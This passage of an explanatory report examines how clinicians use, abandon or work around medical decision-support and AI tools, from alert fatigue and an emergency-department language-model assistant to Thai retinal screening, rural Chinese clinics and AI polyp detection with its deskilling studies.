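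Routines also varied more than they had in New York. In Utah, medical assistants often recorded the patient's history before the clinician came in, and the software could copy those answers into the calculator. Clinics also differed in who read the rapid test for streptococcus and whether the patient waited for the result. The clinicians' experience may have mattered too. The New York figures come from doctors in training, and if experience makes such a tool less useful, established family doctors would have less reason to open it from the start.

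The researchers next offered the tools to nurses. The trial protocol *Reducing prescribing of antibiotics for acute respiratory infections* describes a plan for 48 practices in which nurses would use the rules to care for patients with milder infections. Nurses have more to gain from a rule that supports a decision they would not otherwise make. But in interviews for *Barriers and Enablers*, some nurses were uneasy about patients with a cough, because they had to listen to the lungs and feared missing something serious. Some clinic leaders had also been slow to change routines to fit the nurses' new role.

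### Alerts about a clinical trial

Doctors' response to another rule-based alert fell more slowly. The alert appeared when a patient's record matched the entry criteria of a clinical trial and prompted the doctor to refer the patient to the researchers. *Effect of a clinical trial alert system on physician participation* reports an early success with such alerts. In four months, the number of doctors who referred patients rose from 5 to 42 out of 114, and their referral rate rose tenfold. In a later survey, 77% of the doctors who replied appreciated the alerts. Among those who had ignored every alert, 37% gave lack of time as a reason.

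In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), Embi and Leonard report 36 weeks of responses from 178 doctors who were randomly assigned to receive alerts for a trial that was then recruiting. The doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first, and the rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. This must be a relative decline, because a loss of 2.7 percentage points every two weeks would have brought the rate almost to zero by week 36, when it was still between 30% and 40%.

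At a relative decline of 2.7% per fortnight, a response rate of 50% would fall to about 40% after four months and 31% after 36 weeks, and would halve in about a year. A four-month study like the earlier one would therefore have captured a little over half of the 36-week decline. The observed rate at week 36 was 35%, slightly higher than projected, and Health Data Management's *Study* reports that the decline had levelled off. Embi and Leonard considered the final rate reasonably high.

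The decline is a change within the same group of doctors over time, so randomisation does not help to explain it. Their patients may have changed, or the alert may have kept appearing for patients whom the doctor had already considered. Unlike most decision support, a trial alert creates extra work for the doctor that may not benefit the patient, so doctors might lose patience with it sooner than with a warning about a dangerous drug.

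### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians often don't respond to alerts. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive so many messages, about such complicated patients, that they cannot pick out the useful ones. The second is habituation (which the researchers call desensitization), in which clinicians pay less attention to an alert each time they see it again.

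The remedy depends on the explanation. A hospital with overloaded clinicians should remove unhelpful alerts. If habituation is the problem, it could retire old alerts or change how they look.

Ancker and colleagues analysed records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 warnings about allergies or drug interactions. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which left little room for acceptance to decline.

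The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. By this estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, so a heavy workload alone did not explain the low response.

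Part of this association may run in the opposite direction. A reminder about an overdue vaccination can return at the next visit if nobody acts on it, so clinicians who ignore reminders may receive more of them, and more repeats. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. Some of these overrides were probably sensible, for instance when a patient had already refused a vaccine.

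Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six new reminders from the month of launch. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

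This is weak evidence against habituation because it comes from six reminders and 46 clinicians, and the median clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If these clinicians had become used to reminders in general, they would have accepted a new one at a low rate from the start, leaving little room for a decline. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure may have kept them from detecting effects of both kinds.

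A drop in override rates after a hospital removes some alerts can also be misleading evidence of overload. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. If pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without paying any more attention than before. To show that removing alerts relieved overload, the hospital would have to compare how pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

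Neither habituation nor overload from other alerts explains the fall in use of the New York prediction rules well. The residents saw the tool too rarely to habituate to it. Other alerts may have overloaded them, but that would not explain why they opened this tool so often in the first 90 days. The steady decline that Embi and Leonard reported looks more like habituation, though repeated alerts for the same patients could also have caused it.

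### An AI assistant in an emergency department

The tools described so far follow fixed rules, and the records about them are more than ten years old. But some of the reasons their use declined should also apply to AI. An unhelpful message takes a doctor's time whether a rule or a language model produced it, and an AI system can repeatedly raise the same concern about the same patient.

Clinicians should be less likely to stop using an AI tool because they have learned what it teaches. A doctor can memorise a four-item rule, but not a model that combines hundreds of measurements or writes a new answer for each case, so she may still need the model after a year. AI products also tend to change after launch, which may give clinicians reason to return to a tool they had abandoned or stop using one they had liked. The evidence on AI is also mixed. In the American hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham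 and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected fewer of their tool's positive findings in its second year.

The clearest recent example of declining AI use comes from a trial in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026). The system, SHAKED, combines several language models to advise emergency doctors. The trial included 1,138 patients. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of a large emergency department could use SHAKED while a parallel unit worked as usual. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

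Use nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, according to Yesil. The odds that a doctor opened the system also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 52% after two hours, 36% after four and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the overall decline in use to tired doctors, but a decline within each shift cannot by itself explain a decline from week to week. Every week includes both the early and late hours of shifts, so average weekly use would stay the same unless the shifts changed.

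| What affects use | Week 1, start of shift | Week 1, end of shift | Week 4, start of shift | Week 4, end of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hour of the shift | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Only the week | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The summary may mistakenly present a decline within shifts as a decline over the four-week study. The hourly effect would reduce use from 68% to about 29% in the first five hours of a shift, almost exactly the decline that Yesil reports for the four weeks. If use did fall by more than half in four weeks, it fell much faster than in the New York trial or the study of trial alerts.

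Tiredness is only one possible reason for the decline within a shift. Emergency departments often fill up during the day, which leaves less time for each patient. Towards the end of a shift, doctors may take on fewer new patients and spend more time finishing or handing over existing ones, for whom they need less advice. Hours worked does not distinguish between these reasons.

Doctors kept using the tool for some purposes. The odds that they used it were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology, so they may have learned where it helped. They had little reason to use it to save time overall. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and although consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, the difference could be due to chance.

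A hospital would need to respond differently to the two kinds of decline. If doctors stop using a tool late in the shift but return to it the next morning, they evidently still find it worth opening, and a version that is faster or needs fewer clicks might help. If use at the start of the shift also falls from week to week, doctors may have decided the tool offers them too little, and making it quicker to open would not change that. Four weeks is too short to tell whether use would have settled at 30%, fallen further or recovered as doctors learned which patients it helped with.

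## Workarounds in Thai eye clinics, rural Chinese clinics and intensive care

The residents in New York could leave the risk calculator closed. Other clinicians use systems that are part of a fixed routine or open automatically, and they find workarounds when these systems don't suit their work. Researchers have observed this in Thai eye screening and in rural Chinese clinics. There is less evidence on insulin dosing, and most of it comes from outside intensive care.

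### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can cause blindness if not detected early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the 2020 MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. They emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking photographs at a time and typically waited another week or two for results. When a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses used instant messaging to get an answer within days.

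Google's AI system could read a photograph in less than ten minutes and had detected diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on eight months of observing and interviewing nurses who used it in 11 clinics. Nurses had hoped to get better at reading the photographs themselves and to prove themselves to doctors who dismissed their assessments ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

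The developers had trained the system on high-quality photographs and set it to reject unclear ones, so that it would not miss disease hidden by a blur or a shadow. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. With one photograph per eye and a fifth of photographs rejected, 20% of patients would have at least one rejected if both of a patient's photographs always failed together, and 36% if they failed independently.

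Under the study's original rules, when the system rejected a photograph, the nurse had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected picture, and some tried to retake or edit it. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that others discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time and cost of the trip.

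Slow internet connections caused further delays because the clinics had to upload each photograph for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. Some patients had to come back another day.

The researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary, according to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This gave nurses much less reason to edit photographs or turn patients away, without lowering the system's standard for a clear image. Beede also reports that the system helped nurses identify a positive result confidently and refer the patient sooner. Beede and several of her colleagues on the study worked at Google, but they published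 the system's problems in detail.

Poor photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge, a medical news service, describes an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer.

### Later results from the Thai programme

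*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same photographs. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without sight-threatening disease. The system was therefore accurate in the kind of clinic where nurses had struggled with it.

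These figures give little information about workarounds. The 31.5% of patients who were referred include those with retinal disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs, so we can't tell how many had to travel because of a bad photograph. Any patients whom nurses talked out of taking part would probably be missing from the results.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the study, calls several of the system's supposed advantages "implied but unproven", including that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to go to the specialist. Newer evidence supports that claim. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as the comparison group to attend specialist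 follow-up. An immediate referral can thus help patients who need specialist care, although it can burden others. Yuan and Lee also warn that slow connections and camera problems have no validated solutions, and that specialists may have no room for the extra patients.

Google has since licensed the system to Perceptra, a Thai company. Google Thailand announced about a million screenings over ten years, at no direct cost to patients, in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* (2025). MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* describes plans to use it in public hospitals, for which the partners still needed local approval. Perceptra's main product is still a chest X-ray tool, which more than 630 Thai hospitals use, according to Perceptra (2026). The number of planned screenings doesn't show whether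 nurses still need workarounds, which depends on how many photographs fail and what happens to those patients.

### Two-minute consultations in rural China

Nurses in Thailand had too few usable photographs for their system, and doctors in rural China didn't have time to give theirs the information it needed. Early in 2019 the authorities introduced an AI adviser called Brilliant Doctor in all 18 clinics of Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing. Six months later, for *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians in six of the clinics and spent ten days observing their work. The researchers had no connection with the developer.

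Brilliant Doctor opens in a window beside the patient's record. As the doctor types in symptoms, the software lists possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score, and suggests tests and treatments. The doctor can also click through about 50 questions about symptoms, history, diet and mood, and the software then suggests diagnoses and fills in the record. The developers expected this second method to save work.

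Clicking through the questions takes at least ten minutes, but a typical visit lasts two to four minutes. One participant said that a doctor sees about 75 patients a day, so the questions alone would take at least twelve and a half hours. Anxious patients also crowd into the consulting room and interrupt, and the clinics have few nurses to take histories. Doctors therefore type while the patient is talking and have often settled on a diagnosis before they finish the entry.

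About 80% of patients come for a repeat prescription or a referral and rarely need a new diagnosis. Doctors fill in these patients' records from templates they made themselves. When the software recommends something useful, the clinic often can't provide it. One doctor suspected pneumonia or emphysema in an elderly man with breathing trouble. The software could suggest the right scan, but the clinic had no CT scanner, so the doctor would refer the man to a hospital with or without the advice.

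The software had no link to the clinic's laboratory or pharmacy. It could miss test results that would have improved its suggestions, and it recommended drugs that were out of stock. Doctors kept handwritten lists of available drugs and updated them every week. The software was even less useful to surgeons and doctors of traditional Chinese medicine, because it covered mainly internal medicine.

Doctors worked around these problems. They minimised the window, which covered a third of the screen and sometimes hid the "Save" or "Exit" button. They preferred typing to clicking through the questions. One doctor tried the questions but could reach the next page only by ticking "Not applicable" for those he had chosen not to ask. He did this a couple of times and then stopped using the feature.

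The same doctors found other uses for the software. They looked up drugs in its medical search engine, which was especially useful because the clinic computers had no internet connection. One physician had previously kept a spreadsheet as a "cheat sheet". When no patient was in the room, some doctors read the software's similar cases from leading hospitals to learn from them. Its warnings about dangerous drug combinations replaced hand-drawn charts on the wall.

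Many doctors also compared the software's suggested diagnoses with their own. They felt more confident when the two matched and looked into the case again when they did not. Comparing diagnoses takes less time than answering 50 questions and may catch an error, but agreement can mislead these doctors as it misled CONCERN's users. The doctor and the software may miss the same illness because both base their diagnosis on only the few symptoms the doctor typed in.

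Almost all participants were optimistic about the software's future even though they rarely used it for its main purpose. A survey that asked only whether doctors found Brilliant Doctor useful would have made it look successful. The interviews took place at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether doctors found the other uses at once or only after the main function had disappointed them. The clinics' directors helped recruit the participants, who may therefore have been reluctant to criticise the system more strongly.

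### Insulin dosing at the bedside

Insulin dosing depends even more on prompt and exact information. When a patient is on an insulin drip, a nurse measures their blood glucose repeatedly and adjusts the dose each time by a fixed set of rules. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it high. In intensive care, a computer often calculates the dose, but a nurse still has to take the measurement on time, enter it correctly and adjust the pump.

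*Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm* describes a hospital that replaced the insulin dosing rules its wards had used for 20 years. The patients were not critically ill. Most physicians were satisfied with the new rules, but nurses followed them poorly. Nurses had to do the calculations without a computer, and their workload on medical and surgical wards did not always leave time for this. In other studies of new protocols, nurses' adherence ranged from 55% to 88%, depending partly on how simple the protocol was and how much the staff trusted it.

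Nurses had departed from the new rules before most episodes of low glucose and about half of the episodes of high glucose. The researchers conclude that better adherence could prevent some of these episodes, but such departures may just be common. If nurses departed from the rules in 12% of dose changes, researchers who checked the six changes before each episode would find at least one departure before 54% of episodes, even if departures had no effect. A nurse may also depart from the rules because the patient is already getting worse. To tell a harmful workaround from a sensible one, researchers would need to compare outcomes after departures with outcomes when nurses followed the rules in similar patients.

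Rood and colleagues found that intensive care staff kept to measurement times and dose changes better with a computerised protocol. But computers also allow a new kind of error when a busy nurse notes the measurements on paper and enters them later. For example, a patient's glucose may fall from 10 to 7 millimoles per litre between noon and 2 p.m. If the nurse enters the first value at 1:30 and the software takes that as the time of measurement, glucose will appear to be falling four times as fast as it is. Software that accounts for the speed of the fall could then reduce the insulin too much. Checking the glucose values alone would not reveal the mistake, because both are correct.

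### Which workarounds protect patients and which endanger them

Staff usually adopt a workaround to get through the day's work or spare a patient trouble, but its effects can be quite different from what they intended. The table sorts the examples by their most important effect.

| Main effect | Workaround | Why it has this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protects patients from a bad fit | Retaking a rejected photograph | A clear picture can spare the patient an unnecessary trip |
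| Protects patients from a bad fit | Keeping a list of drugs in stock | The patient gets a prescription that the pharmacy can fill |
| Defeats a safeguard | Editing a rejected photograph | The picture may pass the quality check although it still hides disease |
| Defeats a safeguard | Minimising the adviser's window | The doctor may miss a drug warning along with unwanted advice |
| Corrupts the data | Ticking "Not applicable" for a question nobody asked | The software treats missing information as irrelevant |
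| Corrupts the data | Discouraging patients from joining a study | The results leave out the patients for whom referral is hardest |

Some workarounds, like the delayed sign-off in Brisbane, both help and harm. A Thai nurse who advised a patient against joining the study may have saved him a costly journey, but the patient also lost the chance of a quick result.

Banning a workaround can therefore do harm if the hospital doesn't fix its cause. If the Thai researchers had only forbidden nurses to edit photographs, patients with healthy eyes would still have had to travel. Sending the rejected photographs to a specialist solved the nurses' problem and kept the safeguard.

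In *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, Bora, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) tested a second model at four Thai centres. It used patients' photographs to predict whose eye disease would progress, and the centres scheduled the next screening in order of predicted risk. If a nurse had edited a photograph to get it past a quality check, the change could also affect how soon the patient returned.

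Records can mislead evaluators even when the doctor does nothing wrong. The rural Chinese clinics are not allowed to formally diagnose hypertension, so a doctor who suspects it writes that the patient has high blood pressure and needs further examination. If Brilliant Doctor suggests "hypertension", an evaluator comparing the two entries may wrongly count a disagreement. Wang and colleagues also report that some patients use another person's identity card to get better insurance cover. Their symptoms then enter that person's medical history, which the software may use at that person's next visit.

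### Why usage counts look healthy

Workarounds often look like normal use in the logs. Brilliant Doctor's window opens with every patient record, so a count of openings would show 100% uptake. If a doctor saw 75 patients in a day, read the suggested diagnoses for 5, looked up a drug for 10 others and minimised the window for the remaining 60, she would have used the software for 20% of her patients, but its main function, suggesting diagnoses, for only 7%.

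Workarounds can even increase recorded use. Suppose a Thai clinic photographs both eyes of 100 patients and the system rejects 40 of the 200 pictures. The nurses retake all 40, and half of the new pictures pass. The log now contains 240 uploads, so use appears to have risen by 20% although the clinic has screened no additional patients. If the evaluators keep only the last picture of each eye, they will report that 10% of photographs failed, although the system rejected 20% on the first attempt.

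Measuring uptake only among participants can hide a workaround completely. If nurses persuade 30 of 130 eligible patients not to take part, and the system examines the other 100, uptake is 100% among participants but 77% among eligible patients. The system's log has no record of the other 30, and Beede and colleagues learned of such patients only because they had spent months talking to the nurses.

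## Polyp detection in colonoscopy: trial gains, routine use and performance without the AI

Colonoscopy units have a better measure of a tool's value than usage logs, because a laboratory examines the growths that doctors remove. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and searches the lining while withdrawing the camera. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

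Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the lining of the colon). The endoscopist decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it will miss a polyp behind a fold unless the endoscopist looks there.

### Gains in randomised trials

The latest pooled analysis, *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), combined 21 randomised trials with 19,006 participants to compare nine products with ordinary colonoscopy. With one product, DEEP², endoscopists were 37% more likely to find an adenoma, with a plausible range of 7% to 76%.

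*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a larger analysis of more than 30,000 participants in which the average detection rate was 36.7% without the software and 44.7% with it, or one additional patient with an adenoma for every 12 or 13 examinations. The share of adenomas that endoscopists missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1%. But detection of advanced growths, which include cancers and the most dangerous adenomas, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, or one additional patient in about 83. According to the review, current guidance recommends neither for nor against routine use.

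*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and found that endoscopists were 15% more likely to detect an adenoma with GI Genius and 26% more likely with ENDO-AID, the two products relevant to the studies below.

### Three hospitals that used GI Genius routinely

Three studies found no clear gain from GI Genius in everyday work. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues studied it at Stanford (*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, 2023). Levy, Bruckmayer and colleagues studied it at Sheba Medical Center in Israel (*Artificial Intelligence-Aided Colonoscopy Does Not Increase Adenoma Detection Rate*, 2022). Nehme, Coronel and colleagues studied it at an American referral centre (*Performance and attitudes toward real-time computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy*,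 2023).

| | Ladabaum and colleagues | Levy and colleagues | Nehme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Three months with the tool against earlier examinations, and against five units without it | Six months before and six months after introduction | Examinations before and after introduction |
| Endoscopists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Use of the tool | Switched on in 97.2% of examinations | Installed in every endoscopy suite | Switched on in 52.1% of examinations |
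| Adenoma detection | 41.8% before, 40.1% with the tool | 35.2% before, 30.3% after | No significant change |

The Stanford researchers provided the manufacturer's standard training and taped reminders to the monitors, but did not tell the endoscopists what they expected to find. After they adjusted for changes at the units without the tool, the odds of finding an adenoma were 14% higher with it (confidence interval 17% lower to 56% higher). The Stanford results therefore do not rule out the average gain in the randomised trials, which amounts to about 39% higher odds, although Ladabaum and colleagues say their results contrast sharply with the trials.

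The Israeli study is larger, with 2,175 examinations before the tool's introduction and 1,969 after it (Physician's Weekly, 2022). The decline is too large to be explained by chance, but the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could have caused it. Examinations also became significantly shorter.

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed the Stanford endoscopists after the trial. Half of the respondents recalled trusting the tool beforehand to detect polyps shown on the screen, and 81% said they trusted it at the time of the survey. The increase may be due to chance. About 43% were bothered by boxes around things that were not polyps, such as bubbles, and 12 endoscopists turned off the sound that came with each box. Yet 72% wanted the tool for all their colonoscopies, and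 38% believed it had improved their detection rate. When the researchers showed them the trial results, 62% were surprised.

At the American referral centre, by contrast, endoscopists' opinion of the tool fell. Rex reports in *Another Real-World U.S. Trial of Computer-Aided Detection Fails To Impress* that 62.5% of those surveyed before the tool's introduction expected it to improve detection, but only 23.5% believed afterwards that it did. In the final survey, 82.4% complained of false positives, 58.8% of distraction and 47.1% of longer procedures, although measured procedure time had not changed significantly. These percentages match 14, 10 and 8 people out of 17, so the survey was probably very small. Judged by surveys and usage logs, the tool would have seemed a success at Stanford and a disappointment at the referral centre, but neither study showed a clear improvement in detection.

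### Why trials and routine use might differ

Watkins and colleagues point out that many endoscopists in the randomised trials were experienced and co-wrote the published articles. They knew when the tool was on and what the trial was meant to test. If this made them search more carefully with the tool on, some of the measured gain came from their own effort rather than the software.

Optional use explains less of the gap. If the tool added eight percentage points when switched on and endoscopists used it for half their patients, the hospital would still gain four points. But Nehme and colleagues found no significant gain even in screening and follow-up examinations where the tool was switched on. The Stanford endoscopists also used it almost every time.

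The hospitals' high starting detection rates may have left less room for improvement. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,356 participants at hospitals in Taiwan that already found many adenomas (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). Detection was no worse with the software, but it rose significantly only among patients with a positive stool test, and the additional adenomas were mostly tiny. At Stanford, however, even the endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did not clearly improve.

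Endoscopists may also search less carefully when they expect the software to help. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas. Without the software, an endoscopist brings 90 into view and recognises 80% of them, or 72. With the software, the endoscopist searches more quickly and brings only 80 into view, but recognises 90% of them, which is again 72.

The shorter examinations in Israel fit this explanation, but examination times at Stanford did not change. The Stanford endoscopists disagreed about it. Of the 21 who answered the second survey, 6 thought the tool might have led endoscopists to relax their search, while 48% in the first survey said it had made them focus on exposing the lining better. The endoscopists may also have dismissed some correct boxes after seeing many false ones, much as the breast radiologists observed by Lebovitz and colleagues dismissed most of their tool's marks.

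### The Polish study of examinations without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well endoscopists perform without AI once they are used to working with it. Four Polish centres installed the AI software ENDO-AID between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it.

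The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to allow for the time the endoscopists needed to get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main analysis included 1,443 patients examined without AI.

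| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After installation, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After installation, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's sex, age group and reason for the examination, and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). If the decline reflects the endoscopists' performance, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, they found no adenoma when they would have found at least one a few months earlier.

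The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the endoscopists may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare in the study that the data are also consistent with a fall of nearly half.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who use decision support come to rely on it too much and become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and another in which doctors found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support.

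### Did the endoscopists lose skill?

After installation, the date of the examination determined whether endoscopists used AI, so they could not have reserved it for difficult patients. Assignment by date makes the two groups examined after installation comparable with each other, but not with the patients examined before it.

More of the later patients were men (45.4% compared with 38.0%), and more received sedation. Budzyń and colleagues reply that both differences would normally raise detection, making the decline more striking. But the later patients' median age was also three years lower, and adenomas are more common in older people. The adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it would miss a shift from 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Detection fell in every category, though no single decline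 was statistically significant.

The effect of a change in national policy is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres installed the tool. This freed appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than those seen sooner. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the suspension could have distorted the comparison. It probably also affected the endoscopists' workload, but it is unclear whether the workload rose or fell, because they gained diagnostic patients and lost screening patients.

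The examinations done with AI allow a rough test of why unaided detection fell. In an earlier randomised trial, ENDO-AID raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had fewer adenomas and the endoscopists were as good as before, the unaided rate of 22.4% should rise to about 27% with AI. If the patients were the same as before and only unaided performance had worsened, the rate with AI should be about 34%. The actual rate was 25.3%, much closer to the first prediction.

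The findings could still fit the deskilling explanation if the endoscopists also searched less carefully on AI days, giving the software less to mark. The time they spent withdrawing the camera might have shown this, but the researchers had no data on it.

The decline was also uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and among the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's patients account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible cause, since a group that did unusually well by luck in one period tends to do worse in the next.

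Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, so a general trend in their skills cannot explain the result. That would also make a real loss of skill unlikely. After the start-up period, the study recorded an average of only 39 AI-assisted examinations per endoscopist, not counting any done in screening. If their performance did decline, reduced attention is a more plausible cause than lost ability, and attention may recover quickly.

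The Polish results could also help to explain why the randomised trials look better than routine use. Comparing only the examinations after installation would show detection rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, although both rates are below the 28.4% recorded before installation. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some trials overstate the tool's benefit because they compare it with doctors whose unaided performance has already declined. Before-and-after studies such as the Israeli one avoid this problem because their earlier examinations come from doctors who had not yet used the tool. If the Polish decline came from a change in patients, though, it is not evidence that the trials overstate the benefit.

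### Newer studies that found no lasting decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation among the other possible explanations for that study's result. A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), has since tested for deskilling with a different design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before and during their use of GI Genius, and after the researchers withdrew it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

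The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such a polyp is easier to record than a laboratory-confirmed adenoma, but the count depends on the endoscopist's estimate of size.

| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
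| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the tool. They seem to have kept part of this gain, but three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates, performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. After the researchers adjusted for who performed each examination, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were almost the same as at the start (3% higher, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to 34% higher).

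In the Norwegian study's experienced group, the odds of detection after the AI was removed were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish interval runs from 11% to 47% lower, so both studies are compatible with a true decline of about a fifth in the odds. If the decline was mainly in adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, the Norwegian measure would not have captured it.

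Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested endoscopists after removing the AI tool, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of ability.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline after the tool's introduction, and endoscopists with high detection rates improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But endoscopists may improve through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the tool.

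### What measurement would show deskilling

To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure doctors' performance with the tool off. Suppose a group of endoscopists finds adenomas in 28% of patients without the tool and 34% with it. A year later, their unaided rate has fallen to 22%, but they still reach 34% with the tool. Researchers who measured only the rate with the tool would see no change. If that rate fell instead, the cause could be a change in the software, the patients or the doctors.

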